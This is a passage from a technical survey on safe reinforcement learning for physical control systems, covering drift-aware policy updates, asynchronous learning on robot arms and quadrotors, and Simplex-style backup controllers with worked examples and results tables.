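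Part of the theoretical gain, however, comes from how the regret bound measures drift. The bound sums the drift since the start of the current phase, and a pause starts a new phase. With a steady drift of one unit per second, six seconds of updating contribute 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while three seconds of updating and three of holding contribute (0 + 1 + 2) + (0 + 1 + 2) = 6. Restarting the sum lowers the upper bound on regret, but this does not prove that the actual regret is lower.

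Lee and colleagues ran experiments in three changing environments, but only two test pausing. In the third, a small grid world whose goal moved after 10,000 steps, they compared a learner that forecasts changes with one that only reacts to them. The forecasting learner found the new best policy shortly after step 15,000, and the reactive one never did. They tested pausing on two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, whose reward changed over time. Updating throughout the interval did not always give the highest average reward. The forecasting learner did better than the standard one in most settings, but this comparison combines the effects of pausing and forecasting.

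None of this justifies pausing updates in an unstable system. In both robot tests only the reward changed, so a policy that could control the body before the change could still control it afterwards. The theory also assumes that each trial ends within a second and that the environment stays fixed during it. The regret is a sum over these separate trials and has no term for the state in which one policy leaves the system for the next. In an unstable system, that state determines whether recovery is possible. In the earlier worked example, a one-second pause that delayed the new policy from 5 to 6 seconds would have made recovery impossible.

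### Slow drift

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones, even though the learner has more time to notice them. In their work, "unsafe" means that a new policy performs worse than an existing baseline policy, not that the system leaves a safe set.

Their method, SPIN, estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a trend to these estimates and extends it into the future. It does the same for the baseline. Like the TNO method, it uses separate data to find the candidate and to test it. SPIN replaces the baseline only if the candidate's entire predicted range is above the baseline's. Otherwise it keeps the baseline and gathers more data.

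Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation program in which the user's interests follow a seasonal cycle. They compared it with a method that applies a similar test but assumes a fixed environment, and with one that allows for drift but has no test. A method failed when it installed a policy worse than the baseline, and the target was a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. The table shows each method's failure rate, averaged over many settings.

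| Speed of drift | Test that assumes a fixed environment | SPIN | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The method that assumes a fixed environment failed most often at the slowest non-zero drift speed tested. Faster drift made the measured rewards vary more, which widened the predicted ranges. Fewer candidates then passed the test, so the method kept the baseline more often. This made it safer, but no better at recognising change. The failure rate is zero without drift, so it must also fall when drift is extremely slow. The danger therefore comes from changes that are large enough to matter but too slow to stand out from the noise.

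Caution limits improvement when the environment is stable. Without drift, SPIN improved on the baseline by 0.62 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.85 for the test that assumes a fixed environment. At the slowest drift, SPIN did better, improving by 0.28 compared with 0.12. In a second simulation, which adjusted a diabetic patient's insulin doses as the body's sensitivity changed, both methods achieved similar gains, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target.

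SPIN assumes that a policy's performance changes smoothly. Chandak and colleagues consider this reasonable for gradual wear in a robot's motors or battery, but not for sudden damage. In an unstable system, even gradual wear can break the assumption. An example is the one-variable model x′ = (a − bk)x, where a = 1, bk starts at 1.5, and the motor loses 1 per cent of its original effect each week. After a disturbance of size 1, the squared deviation adds up over time to 1/(2(bk − a)).

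| Week | bk | Total squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 33 | 1.005 | 100 |
| 34 | 0.99 | unlimited |

A trend fitted to the first 20 weeks of reward would predict a mild decline, but the policy stops stabilising the system in week 34. Because bk changes linearly, a monitor that estimated it directly could predict that date. For an unstable system, tracking the margin of stability is therefore safer than tracking the reward.

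### When to hold, slow down or hurry

Keeping the current policy is the safest choice if it still holds the state in an invariant set and the data cannot yet show that a replacement would too. The policy must do this for the machine in its present condition, so a proof from before a fault does not justify delaying an update.

Slow updates are safer when every candidate policy stabilises the system but a switch is not guaranteed to lower the expected cost from the present state. Holding each policy longer then sacrifices some reward but allows temporary growth to die out. It also provides more data for testing the next policy, although under slow drift the extra data helps only if the test accounts for the drift.

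Fast updates are safer when the current policy is not stabilising. The dwell-time theorems do not apply in this case because they assume stable policies. In the earlier value-iteration example, a run of unsuitable policies was harmless when each lasted one step but dangerous when each lasted 60. The urgent step is to install any stabilising policy, which can be replaced with the optimal one later.

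A controller may lack the information to determine which of these cases applies. If it holds every new policy for a fixed dwell time, that time must be shorter than the exit time under the worst policy it might install. The exit time calculated earlier for growth of 10 per cent per step was 24 steps, so a dwell time of 75 steps would be unsafe unless something else could interrupt it.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes a program that automates part of this judgement. It divides the predicted speed of change in the surroundings by the speed at which the learner can adapt. It estimates the learner's speed from the largest recent change the learner handled without an emergency action. If the ratio exceeds 1, the program tightens the safety limits in advance. In a simulated motorway merge with changing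 traffic, this led to fewer safety violations than fixed limits, with a competitive reward. But the program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test mostly left out the delay in noticing a change. The ratio also measures how fast the traffic changes, not how fast the car's own deviation grows, so a value below 1 does not guarantee that a new policy will arrive before the exit time.

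## Experiments on learning while the system keeps moving

A simulator can pause while a learning program computes, so a slow update only makes training take longer. A physical machine keeps moving during the update, and researchers have measured the consequences for two designs. In the sequential design, the program stops acting while it learns. In the asynchronous design, the program keeps acting while learning runs in a separate process or on a separate computer.

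### How a slow update delays the next action

A sequential program reads the sensors, picks an action and sends it to the motors. It then draws a batch of stored transitions and uses them to adjust its value estimates and its policy before reading the sensors again. The time between actions, called the action cycle time, is the total time all these steps take. Larger batches or higher-resolution camera images lengthen the learning steps and delay every action.

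In the asynchronous design, the acting process only reads observations, picks actions and sends them to the robot. It copies the new policy whenever the learning process finishes an update, so a slow update doesn't delay actions. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early system of this kind for a legged robot. A computer on the robot ran the latest policy while a workstation trained the next one, and a person reset the robot when it fell or ran out of space.

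Policy updates are still delayed. If one of the robot's motors weakens, the acting process keeps sending commands on time, but they come from a policy suited to the motor before it weakened until a better policy is ready.

### Tests on two robot arms

*Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots* (Yuan and Mahmood, 2022) is the first systematic comparison of the two designs on a physical robot. A UR5 arm with a camera at its tip faced a monitor showing a red target. In the Reaching task, the target stayed still during each four-second episode. In the Tracking task, it moved and bounced off the edges of the screen. The arm learned from scratch for two hours per run, with five runs for each configuration.

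In each setting, the asynchronous program acted every 40 milliseconds, while the sequential program needed a longer cycle to fit in its updates. The last column gives the furthest a joint could turn between two actions at the arm's speed limit of 0.7 radians per second. With a 40-millisecond cycle, that angle is 1.6 degrees.

| Setting | Batch size | Image size | Sequential cycle | Joint travel per cycle |
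|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 | 160 × 90 | 80 ms | 3.2° |
| High resolution | 128 | 320 × 180 | 120 ms | 4.8° |
| Large batch | 512 | 160 × 90 | 200 ms | 8.0° |

In the baseline setting, the two designs performed about equally well. Yuan and Mahmood suggest that very short cycles also make learning harder, because exploration becomes less consistent and information about a reward has to pass back through more steps. In the two settings that required more computation, the asynchronous program did substantially better. Going from the baseline to the large batch hurt the sequential program more in Tracking than in Reaching, as one would expect if slow reactions were the cause.

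A sequential program with a long cycle also collects less data and makes fewer updates, so these results do not show which disadvantage matters most. *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues, 2025) accidentally separated some of these causes. The researchers trained a Franka arm to move its camera close to a red bean bag. They tested each design with two image sizes and ran each of the four settings 25 times. The asynchronous programs again acted every 40 milliseconds, and the sequential ones every 75 or 80.

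The asynchronous programs earned significantly more reward than the sequential ones at both image sizes. With large images, the asynchronous program made fewer gradient updates (adjustments to its networks) than either sequential program, probably because data moved slowly between its processes. More updates therefore cannot explain its advantage there. The remaining explanations are that it reacted faster and that it collected more data, taking 108,000 steps per run while the sequential programs took 54,000 and 57,600.

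The two studies got different results for updates that need little computing time. Parsaee and colleagues found a clear advantage at 40 against 75 milliseconds, whereas Yuan and Mahmood found none at 40 against 80. The later study had five times as many runs per setting. Yuan and Mahmood had also limited their asynchronous program to one update per action in the baseline setting because they feared it would settle on a poor policy too early. This limit may have reduced the program's advantage.

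Neither arm was an unstable system. Software limits kept both within a safe space, and the arms returned to a starting position after every episode. Parsaee and colleagues report that the Franka arm often halted when the cycle reached about 100 milliseconds. This slowed learning but did no damage, while a drone that stopped acting would fall. Both studies measured reward, so they show how much reward a learner loses by acting late, but not how often a late update lets a system leave its safe set. On a system with the X-29's growth rate of 6 per second, a deviation would grow 1.3-fold between actions 40 milliseconds apart and 3.3-fold if they were 200 milliseconds apart.

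Schenke and Bukarov (2024) used an unstable machine in *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum*. They moved the learning from the real-time control computer to separate hardware, and a safeguard prevented harmful operation during training.

### Splitting the cost of real time

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) splits the regret of a learner in a world that does not pause into three parts. Learning regret comes from not yet knowing the best policy. Inaction regret builds up while the system follows a default behaviour, such as doing nothing, because no new action is ready. Delay regret arises because each action is based on an observation made before the computation began.

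Let T be the total time, I the average interval between actions, M the time the environment takes for one step, and C the time needed to compute an action. Let p measure how predictable the environment is, as the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. In the worst case, the three parts grow in proportion to

- learning: at least √(T/I)
- inaction: (T/I) × (I − M)/M
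- delay: at least (T/I) × (1 − p^(C/M)), with C/M rounded up.

Suppose a game runs at 60 steps a second and a large network needs 0.2 seconds, or 12 steps, to compute an action. A single copy of the network acts once every 12 steps and leaves the other 11 to the default behaviour. Riemer and colleagues propose running several copies with staggered starts. With 12 copies, one finishes at every step. The table gives the inaction and delay terms for one minute of play. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the values are meaningful only relative to each other.

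| Predictability p | One process: inaction + delay | Twelve staggered processes: inaction + delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0.99 | 3,300 + 34 | 0 + 409 |
| 0.9 | 3,300 + 215 | 0 + 2,583 |

Staggering removes the inaction, but every action is still based on an observation 0.2 seconds old. The network can learn to act for the state that will exist when its action takes effect if the game is fully predictable, but most of the gain disappears when the game is unpredictable.

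The video game experiments fit this pattern. In Tetris, where the pieces keep falling, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they ran as a single process. Staggered copies did much better, even for networks of about a billion parameters. On Atari, staggered play surpassed human scores in Krull, which is predictable, but struggled in Boxing, where the opponent behaves randomly. Each process had its own processor core, so the results show what is possible with ample hardware.

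Adding processes raises the number of actions or updates per second without making any single one finish sooner. The X-29's digital controller could tolerate only about 0.04 seconds of extra delay at Mach 0.90, so a dozen copies of a network that takes 0.2 seconds would not help it. The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. After a fault, the loss from using an outdated policy would count as learning regret, but the bound does not describe how that loss grows while the state is diverging.

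### Delay inside the network

The layers of a deep network can also run in parallel, each starting on the next observation as soon as it finishes the last. The network then produces actions more often, but if it has N layers that each take time δ, every action is still based on an observation Nδ old. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) adds shortcuts that carry the newest observation past most of the layers. Each action then combines a quick response to recent data with a more refined response to older data, and the shortest delay falls from Nδ to δ.

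They tested this on simulated robots with layer times of one to four steps. At every layer time, the one-legged Hopper scored as well as it did with an undelayed controller, and Walker and Ant did so at layer times of up to two steps. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, reached only about two thirds of the undelayed score with a layer time of one step. To check whether poor learning was the cause, Anokin and colleagues trained the delayed network to imitate a successful undelayed policy, but it did no better. They concluded that the network could not express a good enough policy within its time limit.

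The delay is longest in vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These models usually compute a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot finishes the old chunk while the model computes the next. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists three problems this causes: the new chunk may not fit the movement already under way, it is based on an old observation, and the robot cannot correct a chunk while carrying it out. In simulated tasks, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) found that performance fell steadily for every method as the delay rose from zero to four steps.

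Robots can avoid these faults by pausing between chunks. In *DelayOPSD*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such execution as accurate and smooth, whereas continuous execution is faster but fails more often and jumps where chunks meet. They trained a model that runs continuously to imitate one that pauses, and it nearly matched the pausing model's success and smoothness. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead uses a small, fast policy to adjust the large model's planned actions to the newest observation just before the robot carries them out. *SmoothRL* (2026) describes a further problem with learning during continuous execution, which is that the learner may update its policy using planned actions that the robot never performed because a newer chunk had replaced them.

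Unlike a robot arm that can hold its position, an unstable machine can pause only if another controller keeps it balanced.

### Adapting through memory

A controller can avoid most of the update delay if it has learned in advance how to behave under many different conditions. In operation, it then only has to work out which conditions it faces. Its policy is a fixed rule that takes recent history into account, so the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't need to be updated.

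In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built such a controller for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. During training in a simulator, the policy received eight numbers that summarised the ground, the load and the strength of the motors. A real robot cannot measure these conditions directly, so a second network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. For example, if a leg moves less than commanded, the load may be heavier or the motor weaker. The second network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second using the latest estimate.

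The robot adapted in less than a second, whereas an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data for each new situation. With plastic over its feet, it crossed an oily sheet in 90 per cent of runs. It also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of only up to 6 kilograms.

The simulated tests come closer than the arm experiments to measuring exits from a safe set, because they recorded falls. Friction, load and motor strength changed about once a second on average. The last column of the table gives the average share of an episode that passed before the robot fell.

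| Controller | Success rate | Time before a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts slowly, from 40,000 recorded steps | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| RMA with its estimates switched off | 52.1% | 0.75 |
| One cautious policy for all conditions | 62.4% | 0.80 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 0.85 |
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% | 0.86 |

The slow method did worse than no adaptation at all, probably because its corrections suited conditions that had already passed. At a hundred steps a second, 40,000 steps take almost seven minutes. RMA's success rate was within three percentage points of that of a policy given the true conditions immediately, so estimating them late and imperfectly lowered its success rate only slightly. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, since the policy given the true conditions still failed in about a quarter of its attempts.

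Quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, are a harder test because they are unstable in flight. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) started with 1,000 different simulated quadrotors and a separate policy for each. They then trained one small network, with only 2,084 parameters, to imitate all the policies. The network's memory is 16 numbers that it updates at every step. From these numbers alone, a simple formula could predict a simulated quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately, although they had not trained the network to estimate it.

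The same network flew ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. In one test, a pilot accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second and then switched on the network with an empty memory, and the network brought the quadrotor to a hover. It also recovered after a blow tilted a quadrotor by more than 90 degrees, and it flew one with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers. Eschmann and colleagues say that the network adapts within milliseconds, which presumably means tens of milliseconds, because training used 100 steps a second. On a fast figure-eight course, its average error was 19 centimetres, only slightly more than the 17 centimetres of a policy trained for that quadrotor alone.

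*MAVEN* (2026) tested changes in mass during a single flight. Magnetic weights, attached while the quadrotor hovered, raised its mass from 330 to 440 and then to 550 grams. One policy flew the same course at each mass without landing. In separate trials, it also kept flying fast when the motors lost thrust.

This kind of memory depends on timely observations. Several quadrotors controlled by RAPTOR bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the fault in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The network infers the aircraft's properties from how its velocity responds to commands, so late readings distort its estimates of both those properties and the aircraft's current state.

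The main limit of these methods is the range of conditions covered in training. RMA's simulator varied motor strength by only 10 per cent in either direction, and its tests covered 88 to 122 per cent of normal strength. A motor that loses two thirds of its effect, as in the earlier worked example, is far outside both ranges. RAPTOR remained stable on a simulated quadrotor with more than twice the highest thrust-to-weight ratio in its training, but its altitude error was large. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the need to train hundreds of specialised controllers first, and a wider range would probably require more of them.

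### Updating the policy in flight

Outside the training range, the controller may still need a policy update. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) continued training a quadrotor's policy during flight. One process corrected a simple model of the aircraft with data from the last few seconds. A second used the corrected model to improve the policy every five seconds, and a third kept sending commands from the latest policy 50 times a second.

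In simulation, they compared this with DATT, which estimates disturbances in flight but keeps its policy fixed. The disturbance was a constant force, twice as strong along each axis as the maximum in DATT's training.

| Average error under the strong push | Original policy, no adaptation | DATT | Policy updated in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 1.23 m | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |
| Circle | 1.48 m | crash | 0.35 m |
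| Figure-eight | 1.36 m | crash | 0.14 m |

DATT crashed on both courses, while the original policy, which did not adapt, flew badly but stayed in the air. An adaptive policy is therefore not necessarily safer outside its training range than a non-adaptive one.

The policy needed two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds, to correct most of the hovering error. A real quadrotor took about as long after the researchers raised its mass from 190 to 260 grams and pointed a fan at it. The aircraft survived the wait because the old policy, though not optimal, still stabilised it, so the push moved it off target but did not make its deviation grow indefinitely. If the old policy had not stabilised it, a deviation that started at a tenth of its limit and grew faster than 0.23 per second (doubling every three seconds) would have passed the limit within 10 seconds.

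In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to make a quadrotor fly faster. Each update took about nine seconds, during which the aircraft carried out about 450 commands from the old policy. Over about 100 seconds of flight, its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. The program sped up the course only while the predicted error stayed below a threshold, and could slow it down again if the error grew. When the 192-gram aircraft had clipped propellers or carried an extra 60 grams, the first policy followed the course poorly, but a single update removed most of the error.

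Here too, the first policy could keep the altered aircraft flying until the update arrived. Neither team kept increasing the interval between updates to the point where a quadrotor crashed, so the trials do not show how late an update could have come.

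## Trials of backup controllers that act while the policy is being learned

The quadrotors that updated their policies in flight survived waits of up to 15 seconds because their old policies still stabilised them. When the learned policy does not stabilise the machine, a simple backup controller that engineers have checked in advance offers similar protection. It takes over when the state comes too close to the limit of what is safe. The learner can take minutes or days to improve its policy, because only the switch to the backup has to be fast.

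### The Simplex scheme

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while the system is running. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, adapted it to a controller that learns in operation. The scheme works as follows:

1. The learned policy controls the machine and may go on learning.
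2. At every step, a monitor combines the state variables into a single number V. It is 0 at balance and 1 at the edge of a region inside the safe set that the backup can keep invariant.
3. If V reaches a threshold below 1, the monitor gives control to the backup.
4. The backup drives the state inwards for a fixed dwell time.
5. The learned policy takes control again.

The dwell time has to be long enough for the backup to bring the state well inside the region. If the backup multiplies the squared distance to its target by at most β at each step, reducing that squared distance from V₀ to δ takes at most ln(δ/V₀)/ln β steps, rounded up. With β = 0.8, going from 0.65 to 0.1 takes at most nine steps. Handing back control earlier would leave the learned policy little room for error and could lead to rapid switching, which can destabilise a system even when both controllers are sound.

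The backup must calculate its commands even when the learned policy is in control. Cao and colleagues warn that the machine could otherwise go out of control while the backup waits for measurements and works out its first command.

### Where to put the switching boundary

The switching boundary must be far enough inside the limit to allow for growth during the switch. Take the one-variable model x′ = ax + bu, with recoverable limit x_r = b·u_max/a. Let T be the time from the moment the state crosses the boundary x_b to the moment the backup's first command takes effect. It includes the sampling interval, the calculation and the motor's response. If the deviation grows at the rate λ under the learned policy, it reaches x_b·e^(λT) before the backup acts, so the boundary must satisfy

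x_b ≤ x_lim·e^(−λT).

Here x_lim is the safe limit or, if the recoverable limit is smaller, a value just below that.

This assumes that λ is known, but the learner may install a worse policy at any time. In the worst case, the new policy pushes outwards with full force throughout T. The sum x + x_r then grows like e^(at), which gives a stricter condition:

x_b ≤ (x_lim + x_r)·e^(−aT) − x_r.

The table applies both conditions to the earlier worked example, where a is 1 per second, λ is 0.5 per second, the safe limit is 1 and the recoverable limit is 2.

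| Switching time T | Boundary if the deviation grows at λ | Boundary for the worst possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 s | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 s | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 s | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 s | 0.78 | none |

If T exceeds (1/a)·ln(1 + x_lim/x_r), which is 0.41 seconds here, no boundary protects against every policy, because a sufficiently bad one could take the state from perfect balance past the safe limit before the backup acted. A backup that acts within 0.1 seconds, with the boundary at 0.71, removes the 4.6-second deadline for a new policy to arrive in this example.

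A machine with momentum needs a switching boundary further inside the safe limit, because its deviation keeps growing for a while after the backup starts to correct it. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) therefore leaves a buffer between the two to allow for delays in sampling, communication, computing and the motors.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) use a different criterion in *Learning When to Act*, a paper on run-time assurance, the general practice of monitoring a controller and overriding it when necessary. They switch to the backup before the deviation is large enough for the backup to need full force. For a backup that pushes in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, full force begins at u_max/k. This is always below the recoverable limit, because bk must exceed a for the backup to stabilise the system. The switching threshold is 1.9 degrees below the point of full force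 on a simulated pendulum and 9 degrees below it on a simulated quadrotor.

### Learning under protection

Cao and colleagues' continual learning machine also trains the learner on the backup's actions. When the backup takes over, the program records the backup's action in the learner's stored experience in place of the unsafe one, so the learner gets examples of how to recover from states near the edge of the safe region.

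The first trial used a simulated cart and pole. The researchers trained a policy with random pushes and random friction, then tested it with friction outside the training range. The cart had to stay within 0.9 metres of the middle and the pole within 46 degrees of upright. They compared the original policy without further learning, the same policy learning without a backup, and the same policy learning with one. To make the test hard, they examined the learning versions after only two to five episodes of further learning. Only the version with a backup stayed within its safe region in all the runs shown. It also learned faster and more steadily.

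In the second trial, a real four-legged robot had to walk at 0.35 metres per second, although its policy was trained at 0.6 in a simulator. The robot had to stay within 11 degrees of its heading and keep its body within 12 centimetres of the commanded height. The backup took over when V reached 0.65 and stayed in control for ten steps. According to Cao and colleagues, neither the original policy nor one that had learned for 20 episodes without a backup could guarantee the robot's safety. With the backup, the robot stayed within its limits in the first 15-second episode and in the later ones they checked. After 20 episodes, or 300 seconds of walking, they turned off the backup, and the learned policy kept the robot safe on its own. They show only individual runs, so the trial doesn't establish how often the scheme would fail.

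### When the backup's model is wrong too

The most serious objection to backup controllers is that they rely on a model of the machine, and the change that made the learned policy unsuitable may also have made the model wrong. Suppose the motor in the worked example loses two thirds of its effect. The recoverable limit falls from 2 to 0.67. The boundary at 0.71, which was safe for the intact machine, is now outside the recoverable set, so the backup takes over too late to succeed. For the backup to work, the boundary would have to be below 0.54.

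Mao and colleagues criticise the assumption in earlier designs that the backup is always safe. When their own backup takes over, it updates its model from the latest sensor readings and computes a new policy and a small region, which they call a real-time patch, where that policy is safe. The patch is centred between the present state and balance, and it must be wide enough to contain the present state without extending beyond the safe set. For example, if the backup takes over at 70 per cent of the safe limit and the patch is centred at 35 per cent, the patch must extend more than 35 and less than 65 percentage points from its centre.

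The updated model need not be exact, but the safety proof assumes a bound on its error. Another routine estimates this error from the current state and adds a correcting action if the estimate exceeds the bound.

Mao and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach four waypoints. The ground changed from flat to rough, with moving obstacles and unexpected patches of ice. The learning programs trained for 4,500 episodes before the test.

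| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Travel time | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, stability-based reward | fell | 0 | – | – |
| Learned policy combined with a physical model | collided | 1 | – | – |
| Run-time assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's backup alone | succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

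Run-time assurance and neural Simplex both had a backup but did not recompute it for the changing ground. Both failed, which supports the case for updating the backup's model. Real-DRL's backup succeeded without any learning, and the learned policy made the trip 18 per cent faster with 19 per cent less energy. The table gives only one outcome per controller, which is too few to judge how reliable each one is.

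A real robot with the same system withstood combinations of kicks, side pushes, random errors in its commands, loads of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back, and an interruption in its computing. However, these disturbances were all sudden, and none permanently weakened a motor.

A backup controller with outdated settings may still work after a moderate change in the system. Haroon and colleagues changed the mass of their simulated machines by up to 30 per cent in either direction without adjusting the backup's settings. Together, the learned policy and the backup kept all the machines stable. On the cart-pole with 30 per cent less mass, the backup had to override almost 14 per cent of the policy's decisions.

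### A library of fallback policies

A single backup policy may also become unsuitable if the surroundings change. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, use a library of backup policies, such as braking or swerving left. At every step, their program simulates each policy a few seconds ahead from the present state, using the latest model and the obstacles it currently detects. It discards any policy that would break a limit and, of the rest, picks the one that leaves the widest range of safe commands. It then changes the normal controller's command only as much as needed to keep it within that range.

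Kim and colleagues use "backup policy" for one that must lead the system to an invariant set, and "fallback policy" for one that only has to stay safe for the simulated period. Fallbacks are therefore easier to design, but a path that is safe for three seconds may end just in front of a wall. If no fallback passes the check, the program uses the one that comes closest to passing, with no guarantee of safety.

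In one simulation, a car travelled at 10 metres per second towards obstacles on a patch of black ice, with no information about the ice until it got there. The researchers had checked beforehand that braking was a valid backup on the normal road, but the ice cut friction to a quarter of its normal level, which roughly quadruples the braking distance. They ran 100 trials with each of several methods.

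| Available fallbacks | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Braking only (four methods) | 62–78% |
| Changing lane to the left only (four methods) | 30–76% |
| Changing lane to the right only (four methods) | 14–82% |
| Library, choosing the smallest change to the command | 34% |
| Library, choosing the widest range of safe commands | 0% |

The fourth row shows that a library also needs a good rule for choosing from it. A program that always makes the smallest immediate change tends to delay an evasive manoeuvre until there is too little room for it. The new method took 6 milliseconds per step. An older method with several backups also had no failures, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, in which the car would travel almost five metres.

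A larger library of backup controllers reduced failures in a simulated warehouse where a quadrotor flew among 45 moving obstacles. The quadrotor failed in 8 of 100 trials with four escape directions and in none with 64, while the average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds. Methods with a single backup controller failed in 68 to 77 trials.

The benefit was smaller in another quadrotor simulation, where the library succeeded in all 100 trials and a related method with one fallback succeeded in 99. In a hospital corridor where stretchers moved faster than the robot and blocked its way, the robot with the library still collided or ran out of permitted commands in 12 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for the best rival method.

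In the ice test, the program also received the correct friction as soon as the car entered the patch. A real car would have to estimate the friction, and the time this took would count towards the switching time T. Kim and colleagues regard building a suitable library during operation as an open problem.

### Finding the recoverable set

Placing the boundary requires knowing which states are recoverable. Engineers can calculate this on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Yun and colleagues avoid the grid by simulating the backup controller from the current state. Their program classifies a state as recoverable if the simulated backup safely reaches, within a fixed time, the small region where a simple controller can hold the machine.

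Engineers only have to prove that the simple controller works in that region. The learned safe-arrival policy that leads there needs no separate proof, because the program checks its path at every step. A poor policy makes the set of states from which the system can recover smaller than necessary, but the remaining states are still safe if the model is correct. The simulated lane-keeping vehicle has only three state variables, so the researchers could compare the result with a grid calculation. On the cross-section they examined, the learned backup's set covered 98 per cent of the largest possible set.

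For the quadrotor, which has ten state variables, a backup designed by formula recovered from 36 per cent of states near the ceiling, and a learned backup recovered from 69 per cent. The learned backup also reduced the average position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. The quadrotor did not hit the ceiling with either backup in 10,000 test episodes.

When Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer after training, no episode was safe. They had deliberately set a course that passed through the ceiling, so training encouraged the policy to push against the limit and rely on the layer to stop it. By contrast, Cao and colleagues' four-legged robot no longer needed its backup after 20 episodes. Whether an operator can switch off a backup may therefore depend on whether the task drives the machine towards its safety limits.

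If the motor has weakened and the simulation does not include the fault, the program will accept states from which the real machine cannot return.

### The time a backup needs

A backup controller with a fixed rule needs very little computing, but one that adapts to the present state needs more. In the continual learning machine, computing a new backup policy usually takes 10 to 40 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues tested a library of 20 policies on a real quadrotor that avoided virtual obstacles. The library took about 32 milliseconds per step on the onboard computer, which sent commands every 50 milliseconds.

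These times are much shorter than the minutes or hours of policy training, but they are not negligible. At a growth rate of 6 per second, as in the X-29, a deviation grows by 27 per cent in 40 milliseconds, so the switching boundary would have to be at least 21 per cent inside the limit to allow for this growth alone.

Cao and colleagues had to trade reliability for speed, even though their backup controller calculates continuously. One of their two mathematical solvers gave more reliable answers, but passing data to and from it would have added delay, so they used the other one on the robot.

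### Whether protection slows learning

A backup controller can hinder learning. After a hard switch, the machine carries out the backup's action whatever the learned policy proposes. Different bad proposals then lead to the same result, which doesn't show which of them was worse.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated cart-pole. The backup always pulled the cart towards the middle of the track, while the three tasks were to hold it at the middle, 10 centimetres away and 20 centimetres away. In the two off-centre tasks, the backup intervened less and less often until about 20,000 steps, when this improvement stopped and the errors in the learner's value estimates rose sharply.

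Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead of switching between them. The backup's action gets a weight w and the learned action gets 1 − w. Let d be the remaining safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge. The weight is then

w = (e^(q(1−d)) − 1)/(e^q − 1),

where the program learns the sharpness q during training. Halfway to the edge, the backup's weight is 38 per cent if q is 1 and 8 per cent if q is 5. At the edge, the backup has full control whatever the value of q. Mixing also reduces the learner's random exploration near the edge, where a deliberate error would do the most harm.

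The table gives the average return over five training runs, with the number of safety violations in brackets.

| Task | No backup | Simplex | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
| Blood glucose | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 741 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

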